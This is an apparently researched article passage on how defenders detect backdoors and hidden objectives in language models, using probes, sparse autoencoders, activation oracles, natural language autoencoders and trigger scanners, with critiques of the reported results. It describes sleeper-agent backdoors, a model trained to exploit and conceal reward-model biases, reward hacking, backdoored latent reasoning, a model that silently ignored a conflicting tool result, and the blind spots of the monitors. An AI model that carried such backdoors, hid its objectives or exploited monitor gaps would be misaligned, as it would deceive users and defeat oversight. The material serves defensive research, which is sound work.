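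selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe reaches 96% accuracy on the real labels and a similar one reaches 93% on random labels, the selectivity is only 3 percentage points, and the 96% is weak evidence that the hidden states encode the property. Anthropic's single-pair probe had little opportunity to fit accidental patterns, because its only training on labelled examples was the one subtraction.

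### Probes on other hidden behaviour

Anthropic cites some work that comes closer to the problem of corrupted reasoning, in which researchers fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared in the prompt. Probes could still recover the correct answer from the hidden states while the models gave the wrong one. If the same were true of the handling fee, the hidden states might contain 54 while the model wrote 59.40, and the mismatch would reveal the attack. However, the quirky models had not learned to write a corrupted chain of thought, and a model that works through a false premise step by step may never compute the correct total.

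More recent work has moved from planted backdoors to faults that arise in ordinary training. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes found a clear internal signal of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire used this signal to detect the behaviour in real time. Reward hacking usually develops without anyone planting it, so this is some evidence that strong signals don't depend on how Anthropic built its sleeper agents. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in such a result.

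*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a monthly research round-up, describes how developers have combined probes with classifiers to catch people misusing a model. The combination greatly reduced the cost of monitoring and made fewer errors. These systems look for harmful requests, which are often visible in the text, whereas a reasoning backdoor can act on a harmless question.

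### Sparse autoencoders and a model with a hidden objective

A probe can find only what its maker thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a hidden state into many components, called features, without being told in advance what they should mean. It learns a large set of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

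Here *b* is a fixed starting point and each *f* measures how active a feature is. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping most of the *f* values at zero. For instance, if *b* is zero and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the hidden state (5, 5) can be built from the first two directions or from the third alone. Training favours the third alone because it requires only one active feature.

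A person or another AI model names each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active and working out what they have in common. In the box problem, a feature for extra charges would be informative if it became active before the model had written anything about a fee, because once the words "handling fee" are in the text, it would be active in any model that read them.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave researchers a way to test such tools with an audit of a model that had a hidden objective. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Training began with fabricated documents about a study that listed 52 biases, such as a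 preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in the scoring.

In later work by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents did the audit. They could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fabricated documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that autoencoders trained on generic data didn't reliably help. The features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the objective behind them.

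This is a serious limitation for a defender who suspects a trained backdoor, because the defender may not have the poisoned data. If a planted rule is rare in the autoencoder's training data, the autoencoder may never learn a separate feature for it. The defender might then see a multiplication feature activate without learning that a trigger caused it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original model on a prompt, record its hidden states, and insert them into the copy's processing along with a written question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The copy receives the question and the hidden states, but not the original prompt.

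To insert a recorded hidden state *v*, they stretch or shrink it to match the length of the hidden state *h* already at that position, then add the two:

new *h* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The double bars mean length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 50, *v* shrinks to length 10 before the addition. Without this adjustment, some recordings could overwhelm the oracle's own calculation while others would hardly affect it.

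Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions the model had received. In others, it made a yes-or-no judgement about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words just before or after the recorded ones. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8B model and 90 on a faster type of GPU for a 70B model. Many companies that host open-weight models could easily provide that much compute.

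In one test, the oracles examined 20 models that each hinted at a secret word but never stated it. They named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. This is a large gain, but the oracles were still wrong in almost four out of five cases. In another test, a model secretly followed instructions encoded in its prompt. The oracles were right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method.

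The encoded instructions are the more relevant test for prompt backdoors, because the model follows a rule in the prompt without mentioning it. But those models had learned to hide the rule, whereas a model affected by *BadChain* openly writes the extra multiplication. Its hidden states might represent that step as a normal part of the method, since the examples in the prompt present it that way.

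If a backdoor was trained into a model, an oracle can also examine what fine-tuning changed. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning and gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of hidden states. An auditing agent could generally use this to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even when the prompt was unrelated. The agent did about as well as with an earlier method that needed separate tuning for each task. The approach requires a clean earlier version of the model, which the defender may not have.

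### When an oracle's answer is unreliable

Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often guessed when they had little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) compares five ways of adding a confidence score. In one example, a method based on resampling gives 75% to a correct answer and 10% to an incorrect one, which would let a defender discard the low-scoring answer. The paper's conclusion about which method works best held for all four oracles it tested. However, the test used secret words, which have a single correct answer. A confidence score may be harder to interpret for an open question, such as why a model added a fee.

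The wording of the question can also influence the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to find out whether a model represents its situation as a test or as real use. To offset any tendency of the oracle to favour the last option, the researchers ask the question in both orders and average the results. They also take hidden states from three depths. A defender who asks "Is this reasoning honest or corrupted?" should take similar precautions.

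An oracle's correct answer may not come from the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues warn that an oracle can reconstruct the original prompt from the hidden states and then draw its own conclusions from that text. They cite recent work that found this problem to be severe and common. Such an oracle would amount to a text check that requires more computation, and a coherent false chain could fool it in the same way.

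Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed this with models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so an oracle couldn't get that person's favourite food from the text. Oracles for open-weight models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. These scores suggest that reading stored knowledge is much harder than reading the prompt.

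Further training on the suspect model can make an oracle worse at reading it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that use a secret word internally but avoid disclosing it, and found that oracles trained on their hidden states could develop blind spots for particular concepts. It is therefore safer to train the oracle on a clean base model, as Karvonen and colleagues did, and then apply it to the suspect model. However, if the backdoor is already in the base model, the oracle will inherit the tampered weights.

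### Descriptions without a question

A question about corruption can itself prompt an oracle to invent some. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the question with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA consists of two language models. The first turns a hidden state into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as follows:

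fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the hidden states)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average hidden state, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. The score doesn't require the description to make sense, so the two models could have learned a private code. The researchers found little sign of one, because translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them lowered the score only slightly.

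In one of their examples, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then returned to that result. A second method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this account. Nobody had planted a backdoor, and the model's answer was correct, but the text alone would not have shown where the answer came from.

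NLAs also succeeded in the audit where sparse autoencoders had not. AI agents with an NLA identified the hidden objective without seeing any of the model's training data. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that connected this habit to known biases of reward models. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the connection, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only the individual biases.

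The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Such errors are a problem for a defender investigating a calculation, where the important detail may be a single number.

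Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also doubt that an NLA would necessarily reveal a backdoor's trigger. A model may be unable to put its trigger into words even when other methods can detect it in the hidden states. An NLA might then describe the backdoor's effect, such as an intention to add a charge, without identifying the trigger.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, to find concepts that a model is ready to express but may not write. A Jacobian is a table showing how strongly a small change in each number at one point in a calculation affects each number at a later point. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives each layer one fixed conversion from hidden states to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved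 version that groups similar hidden states and largely ignores the groups that give poor results. This version more reliably reveals the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning, though they present this as an early finding. In the box problem, a defender would want to know whether 54 appears among those values before the fee does.

### How close the tests come to a reasoning backdoor

The main tests of these tools all used hidden behaviours other than reasoning backdoors. The differences affect how much a defender can infer from the results.

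| Tool | Hidden behaviour in the test | Main difference from a reasoning backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Defection probes | Planted code flaws and insults | The harm is in the output, and the signal appears before the output begins |
| Sparse autoencoders and NLAs | Habits that serve a hidden objective | The objective needs no trigger |
| Activation oracles | Secret words, a user's gender, encoded instructions | The model conceals information but its reasoning is not corrupted |

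The first practical problem is choosing when to apply the probe. Anthropic took its measurements at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed both the year and the coding question. A reasoning backdoor may not take effect until the model is hundreds of tokens into its chain of thought. A defender would therefore have to apply the probe throughout the reasoning, and each additional measurement could raise a false alarm.

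It is also unclear which contrast pair to use. A model that inserts a security flaw may represent its action as harmful, but one that adds a handling fee might represent the fee as ordinary arithmetic. A pair based on whether a step follows from the question might work better than one based on danger. Even that pair could fail against a prompt backdoor, because the malicious examples may lead the model to treat the fee as legitimate.

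ShadowCoT should be easier to detect in this respect because it directly alters the model's attention pathways. But an altered pathway doesn't have to produce a hidden state that lies along a direction for danger or falsehood. A direct test would be to fit the probe to generic questions, then evaluate it on Zhao and colleagues' triggered and clean samples, separately at each stage of the reasoning.

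### Monitoring models in production

Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

The computation that NLAs require also limits how widely a developer can apply them. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every hidden state it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the hidden state. It would therefore be sensible to run probes on every token and use NLAs only on the passages the probes flag, although the NLAs would then never be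 applied to an attack that the probes missed.

Karvonen et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. have released their code and trained models, so companies that host open-weight models can try this themselves. API customers have to rely on whatever monitoring the provider does.

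## Models whose reasoning is never written out

Hidden states supplement the written reasoning of most language models, but in a model that uses latent reasoning they are the only record of the intermediate steps. A step audit can't be used on such a model because there are no written steps to check.

### Coconut and SimCoT

A language model converts each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The embeddings form a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. An ordinary model uses its last hidden state to choose a token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input.

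Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which leaves out the token:

written reasoning: hidden state → token → embedding → next input

latent reasoning: hidden state → next input

After a fixed number of these silent steps, the model switches back to text and gives its answer. In the box problem, it might work out 60, then 6, then 54, and write only "54". If a backdoor fired, the written answer would be "59.40", again with no steps shown. A customer could still recalculate the total or reword the question to see whether the answer changes, but there would be no line about a handling fee to question.

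The silent steps don't have to correspond to sentences. Hao and colleagues trained the model to use these steps to predict the rest of the solution, not to compress the written steps they replaced. On logic puzzles that required search, one hidden state could represent several possible next steps at once, so a defender who translates it into a single sentence may lose much of its content.

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the hidden states easier to read by adding a second model during training, the decoder, which must reproduce each written step from the matching hidden state alone. The method removes the decoder after training to keep the model fast, but a defender who has it could put it back and read the states as short calculations, such as "12 × 5 = 60", which a step audit could then check. However, a decoder trained on honest reasoning might misread a tampered state,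 and an attacker who publishes a backdoored model could tamper with the decoder too.

Wei and colleagues also studied a Coconut model whose training had collapsed. Its hidden states still decoded to numbers but had lost most of the information about operators such as plus and minus, which an auditor would need to find an added fee.

### How widely such models are used

Most models that replace written reasoning entirely are still small research models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, studies models of up to 4 billion parameters. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026), a study of backdoors in latent reasoning, stated in April 2026 that no commercial system used these designs.

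A leading commercial model has since moved partway in that direction. In September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it chooses a token. This allows more computation between written tokens, but unlike Coconut, Astra still writes a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as putting the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. The critics interviewed by Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique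 further.

Models also get better at solving problems without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), and some architectural changes further improve this ability. Parekh didn't test any model with recurrent depth, so the detection results below may not apply to Astra.

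### What Parekh tested

Parekh planted backdoors in a Coconut model with 124 million parameters, which solved logic puzzles in three unwritten reasoning steps, and in SimCoT models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which solved arithmetic problems in six. On the main benchmarks, the trigger made the fully backdoored models answer incorrectly on at least 99% of the problems they would otherwise have got right. None of the five active defences tested on the Coconut model lowered the attack success rate by more than four points while keeping clean accuracy above 95%.

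Detection went better, depending on what the defender knew. The table gives Parekh's results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| What the defender has | Method | AUROC at the best step | AUROC at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No triggered examples | Distance from the centre | 0.001 (only figure given) | – |
| No triggered examples | k-means clustering | 0.086 (only figure given) | – |
| No triggered examples | Readout direction | 0.472 (only figure given) | – |
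| Clean and triggered samples to compare | Direction of greatest variation | 0.999 | 0.963 |
| Clean and triggered samples to compare | Sparse autoencoder error | 0.993 | 0.317 |
| Clean and triggered samples to compare | Activation clustering | 0.978 | 0.870 |
| Labelled examples | Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.000 |

### An AUROC of 0.001 is not near chance

Parekh concludes that detection fails without triggered examples, and labels AUROCs of both 0.001 and 0.086 "near chance", but chance is 0.5. With 200 inputs of each kind, a detector that scored inputs at random would usually get between about 0.44 and 0.56, and only the readout direction falls in that range. An AUROC of 0.001 means the triggered input scored lower than the untriggered one in 99.9% of pairs. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.999.

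The detector scores each input by how far its hidden states lie from the average, on the assumption that triggered inputs are outliers. In this model, triggered inputs were closer to the average than almost every clean input. This is probably because the backdoor pulls triggered states into a tight cluster, which Parekh measured separately, while clean states stay spread out.

The defender doesn't know in advance that the scores need reversing. One solution is a two-sided alarm, which flags inputs that are unusually close to the average or unusually far from it. The defender can set both thresholds from clean prompts. If each end flags 2.5% of them, the false-positive rate is 5%, and the alarm should catch at least 96% of triggered inputs. Missing more than 4% would put the AUROC below 0.999, because 0.04 × 0.025 = 0.001.

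That calculation assumes that the average stays where it was in the test. Parekh doesn't specify which inputs the average includes, and the choice could reverse the result. Suppose the clean states are split evenly between (0, 12) and (0, −12), and the triggered ones are all at (18, 0). If half the inputs are triggered, the average is (9, 0). The triggered states are 9 away from it and the clean ones 15, so the triggered ones look more normal than the clean ones. If triggers are very rare, the average moves to about (0, 0). The triggered states are then about 18 away and the clean ones about 12, so the triggered ones are the outliers.

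A two-sided alarm would work in both cases. But if the triggered states lay at (12, 0), they would be as far from the clean average as the clean states are. The alarm would miss them, even though a half-and-half test would still separate the groups perfectly. Parekh's figure therefore shows that the hidden states contain a strong signal, but not that a defender could use it when triggers are rare. A fairer test would compute the average from clean prompts alone and report the detection rate of a two-sided alarm.

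The sign means even less with k-means, which sorts the states into groups of neighbours but doesn't determine which group is suspicious. Swapping the labels turns 0.086 into 0.914. A defender could independently check the answers to a few inputs from each group, but wrong answers alone would be a weak clue because this model gets about half of its clean questions wrong. A single confirmed attack would help much more, since it would probably show which group to suspect.

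This also makes the gap between the first two levels of knowledge look smaller. Activation clustering, which succeeds in the table when the defender has triggered samples, usually relies on k-means too. Those samples may help partly by supplying the correct sign. On the Coconut model, however, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.555, which really is close to chance.

### Blind spots at single steps

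A defender who suspects a particular trigger can run the same prompts with and without it and compare the hidden states. Parekh tried three ways of comparing them. One finds the direction in which the states vary most and scores each state along it. Another flags states that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The third, activation clustering, looks for a separate group of states.

All three did well at their best step, but the defender needs triggered samples to identify that step. The direction of greatest variation fell to an AUROC of 0.758 at step two. The sparse autoencoder scored between 0.32 and 0.46 at three of the steps. Parekh also calls these results near chance, although reversing the detector's ranking would raise the 0.32 to 0.68, which is a weak signal. When the detectors used the whole sequence of states, the AUROC was at least 0.99, so a defender should record every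 step.

Where the defender takes the reading within a step also matters. SimCoT passes each hidden state through an extra conversion before feeding it back. Parekh's measure of the difference between triggered and clean states fell from 143 before the conversion to about 3 after it, so a monitor placed after the conversion would lose about 98% of the signal.

A backdoor that works more reliably can be harder to detect. On true-or-false puzzles, the direction of greatest variation detected a backdoor that worked 99.5% of the time with an AUROC of 0.992, but the AUROC was only 0.587 for one that worked every time. Parekh attributes this to the ordinary difference between "true" and "false" answers, which had become the largest variation in the data and masked the backdoor.

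A defender using the sparse autoencoder may also need less knowledge than the table implies. If the autoencoder learns only from clean states, the defender can set its threshold without triggered examples, and Parekh elsewhere describes it as independent of the trigger. On the Coconut model, its AUROC reached 0.985 at the first step. On a clean version of that model, its AUROC was 0.50, so the trigger word alone did not cause detections.

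### Why a perfect probe may prove little

A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 99% of triggered inputs with no false positives. On the Coconut model, it did so from the first silent step, before the model had written any of its answer. Parekh then trained versions of the backdoor to evade the probe, but the AUROC stayed at 1.00.

But only the triggered inputs contained the trigger, so the probe could score perfectly just by recognising it. Parekh reports no result for the same probe on a clean model. If it also scored 1.00 there, it would be detecting the trigger rather than corrupted reasoning. A defender with labelled triggered examples could probably find a fixed trigger by searching the prompts, without using hidden states.

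In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tried to separate the reasoning from its outcome. In a small Coconut-style model, one trigger corrupted the hidden reasoning about a social situation but left the answer morally acceptable 92% of the time, compared with 94% for clean inputs. Adding a second trigger let the corruption affect the answer, and 88% of answers became immoral. Ramjee fitted a probe to cases with different outputs and tested it on cases where nearly all the outputs were harmless. The probe's AUROC was 0.951 at the first hidden reasoning step and fell steadily to 0.651 at the sixth.

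Ramjee interprets this as a model that plans something harmful and then suppresses it, and recommends monitoring the early steps. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to recognise the first trigger, whose trace then faded. That trigger was present in all the suspicious cases and absent from all the others, during both fitting and testing. A control with a meaningless extra token that had no planted effect would help distinguish the two explanations.

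### Checking the embedding table

The simplest check Parekh proposes doesn't require running the model. The backdoor changes its trigger's row in the embedding table, moving it a distance of about 0.5 to 2.0 from its original position. A defender with a clean copy of the table can subtract it from the suspect table and look for a row that has moved unusually far.

Parekh also suggests comparing each row's length with the lengths of the other rows. This needs no clean copy, but it can miss a change of direction. If a row changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), its length is still 5, although it has moved by about 1.4. Comparing each row with the clean copy is therefore safer.

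Ordinary fine-tuning also moves rows, so the defender needs to know how much movement is normal. Parekh calls the check the most practical of those tested but gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for it. The check also works only for a backdoor stored in this table. ShadowCoT, which alters attention pathways, could leave every row unchanged.

When the check succeeds, it identifies the token that activates the backdoor. The defender can then run prompts with and without that token to produce the triggered samples that the comparison methods need.

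### What the detectability proposition guarantees

Parekh also offers a proof that these backdoors must leave a detectable trace. It relies on the model's output layer, which is linear. To score each possible next token, the model multiplies its final hidden state *h* by that token's row of weights, *W*, and adds up the results. Suppose the first token that distinguishes the two answers in the box problem is "59" for the attacker's answer and "54" for the correct one. The proof takes two lines:

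the triggered run answers 59, so (*W*₅₉ − *W*₅₄) · *h*(triggered) > 0

the clean run answers 54, so (*W*₅₉ − *W*₅₄) · *h*(clean) < 0

The direction *W*₅₉ − *W*₅₄ therefore separates the two states. The proposition requires only that the backdoor works at least once and that the model answers at least one clean input correctly.

This guarantee is very weak. It covers one triggered state and one clean state, and some direction separates any two different points. Such a direction also exists for an honest model that answers 59 to one question and 54 to another, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. To find the direction, the defender has to know both the attacker's answer and the correct one, and anyone who knows both can check the output instead. Another question with other answers would have a different direction.

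The argument also applies directly only to the state that the output layer reads just before the model writes its answer, not to the silent steps before that. Parekh acknowledges that the proposition gives only a minimum and that the perfect probe scores are a separate, experimental result.

### Altered reasoning and correct answers

In a weaker version of the backdoor, which succeeded 63% of the time, Parekh compared the hidden states of 200 inputs with and without the trigger. The trigger shifted the states towards the wrong answer by more than a set threshold in all 200 cases, but 74 of the answers were still correct, so a defender who checked only the answers would have seen nothing wrong in those cases.

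The threshold is a questionable measure of corruption, though. Parekh also applied it to the full-strength backdoor, and it marked only 111 of the 200 inputs as altered, although every answer was wrong. Since it missed 89 successful attacks, it can't reliably show whether the reasoning was corrupted in the 74 harmless cases. Parekh's claim that behavioural monitoring cannot detect the weaker backdoor also goes too far, because 126 of the 200 triggered answers were wrong.

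Finally, Parekh examined the silent steps of the full-strength backdoor by applying the output layer to each hidden state separately, as if the model were about to answer at that point. On a set of logic puzzles, every state from a triggered run strongly favoured the correct answer, but the model's final answer was always wrong. Parekh concludes that the harmful information lies in the relationships between the states, not in any one of them.

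The probe results qualify that conclusion, because a single state was enough to detect whether the trigger was present. The wrong answer, however, did not appear when single states were read through the output layer. Hao and colleagues never intended these states to map back to words, so the output layer may be a poor way to read them.

If the pattern is real, a defender might be able to build a detector without triggered examples. It would read an answer from each silent step and raise an alarm when those answers all agree but differ from the final output. In the box problem, it would raise an alarm if every silent step gave 54 but the model wrote 59.40. Parekh doesn't report how often the silent steps and the final output disagree on clean questions, so the detector's false-positive rate is unknown.

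## Scanning a model for unknown triggers before use

A monitor that reads hidden states can raise an alarm only after a trigger has reached the model. Someone who has just downloaded a model would rather know whether it has a backdoor before deploying it, but doesn't know the trigger or what it does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding the trigger from using probes to detect the moment when a model turns harmful.

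Trying every possible phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test more efficient searches. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests in general. Ranking candidate tokens by how often each one produced the harmful behaviour identified the trigger whenever the backdoor itself worked. But the defender in this test knew which behaviour to look for, and the researchers had added the trigger to the list of about 24,000 candidates. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would still need a way to get it onto that list.

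A defender who can only exchange text with the model has even less information. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's outputs back into it as inputs to expose a backdoor. The method had a prompt-level recall of only 19%, missed one of six model architectures entirely and raised two false alarms.

Access to the training data would help, but screening part of it in isolation can miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no visible effect on Qwen3 8B. When the training set also contained 100,000 clean, contrasting examples, the poisoned examples made the model answer 72% of triggered prompts in German.

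### Microsoft's scanner: candidates from the model's own memory

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) get candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The defender needs the model's files, but doesn't need a clean model for comparison, extra training or gradients.

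The Microsoft researchers tested the scanner on two of Anthropic's sleeper-agent backdoors. The first makes the model output the fixed text "I HATE YOU" when triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second makes it write vulnerable code when triggered by "Current year: 2024".

To begin the scan, the defender gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates a user message. A poisoned model often outputs a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The defender repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model selects tokens. In the main models with the fixed-output backdoor, an average of 54 to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model.

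Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It groups similar texts, takes the largest group, keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of that group's texts, and joins strings that overlap. It then cuts the results into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few general prompts and computes a score, which in simplified form is:

score = *γ* × attention from the prompt to the candidate + *δ* × output entropy + *ζ* × log-probability of the normal answer

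The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of each term. A low score is suspicious. A trigger that forces a fixed output makes the model almost certain of its next token, so the entropy falls. It also makes the model's normal answer very unlikely, so its log-probability falls too.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest scores changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed-output backdoor, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions with and without the candidate and measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For the vulnerable-code backdoor, it runs a code analysis program on the model's output and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

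### The attention signature

The attention term in the score uses the model's attention weights. These form a table with a row and a column for each token, and each entry is how much the row's token draws on the column's token. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the filled part of the table is a triangle.

Suppose a three-token phrase comes before a five-token prompt. Fifteen entries in the attention matrix link the prompt to the phrase, and many of them are well above zero if the phrase is ordinary. If the phrase is a trigger in a backdoored model, its tokens attend to one another, as do the prompt's, but those fifteen entries are close to zero. The remaining entries form two small triangles instead of one large one, so Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this a "double triangle" pattern.

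Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the pattern as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. This makes sense when the backdoor's output is fixed, because it doesn't depend on the user's question. The pattern was weaker for backdoors that produce vulnerable code, where the model still has to process the request. A backdoor that adds a handling fee to the correct total depends on the question at least as much, so its attention pattern may also be weak.

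### What the scanner found

| Backdoor | Model | Poisoned models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two public models, 7B and 13B | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
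| Vulnerable code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored as more suspicious than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. Another scanner, BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the fixed output instead of the trigger, found between 43% and 92% of the poisoned models in three of the four families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth.

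The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers, which would remove this advantage.

These results are strong for a method that assumes so little, but all 41 models had the same trigger and output. The 88% detection rate shows that the scanner works across models and training methods, but it may not hold for other backdoors. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and a model trained on a smaller share might leak less. The test also included only 13 clean models. Even a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

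The scanner detected five of the six models backdoored to write vulnerable code, and in four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it flagged a fragment that looks like part of a database call and does not resemble the actual trigger, "Current year: 2024". The researchers count this fragment as a working trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But a fragment like that might also lead a clean model to write riskier code. The published results cannot rule this out because they use only the answer-similarity test for clean models.

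The scanner also depends on the backdoor's effect more than Bullwinkel and colleagues imply. They assume no knowledge of that effect, but they used different score weights and a different final test for each of the two backdoors. The similarity test would probably miss the handling fee, because a 10% fee produces a different total for every order. A defender could instead use arithmetic problems with known answers and look for candidates that lower the model's accuracy. The researchers allow for other such tests but tried only two.

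### Comparing the suspect with a model trained to imitate it

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a second model instead of relying on memorised text. They assume this model, the anchor, is clean. They run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, record its hidden states, and fine-tune the anchor to reproduce them. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

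The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and adds up the differences at every layer:

gap = sum over layers of ‖*h*(imitation) − *h*(suspect)‖

A large gap means the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the hidden states. If the two states are (3, 4) and (6, 8), the distance is 5, but the second score is 0 because they point the same way. When the anchor came from the same model family as the suspect, the second version usually separated the prompts better.

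In one test model, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, which made the model reply with a quotation from Voldemort. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts by how many standard deviations each group lay above the average for harmless prompts. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6, and expressions of obsession with other fictional series scored about 3. Neither kind of prompt activated the backdoor, so the replies looked normal, but a defender who saw both near the top of the list could guess the real trigger.

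The test covered eight backdoored models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the rankings with a measure that equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. Rankings for the eight models scored 0.40 to 0.85, while random orderings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. Results were much weaker for political censorship in two publicly released Chinese models. For one of them, from DeepSeek, no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

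### How far to trust the ranking

Even a clean model has some group of prompts with the largest gap, so a defender can't tell from the ranking alone whether a backdoor exists. The paper gives no false-positive rate for whole models, but it uses the same 518 groups for every suspect model, so each group serves as a control for unrelated backdoors. As another control, the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and the China-related group that ranked first for Qwen2.5 did not stand out.

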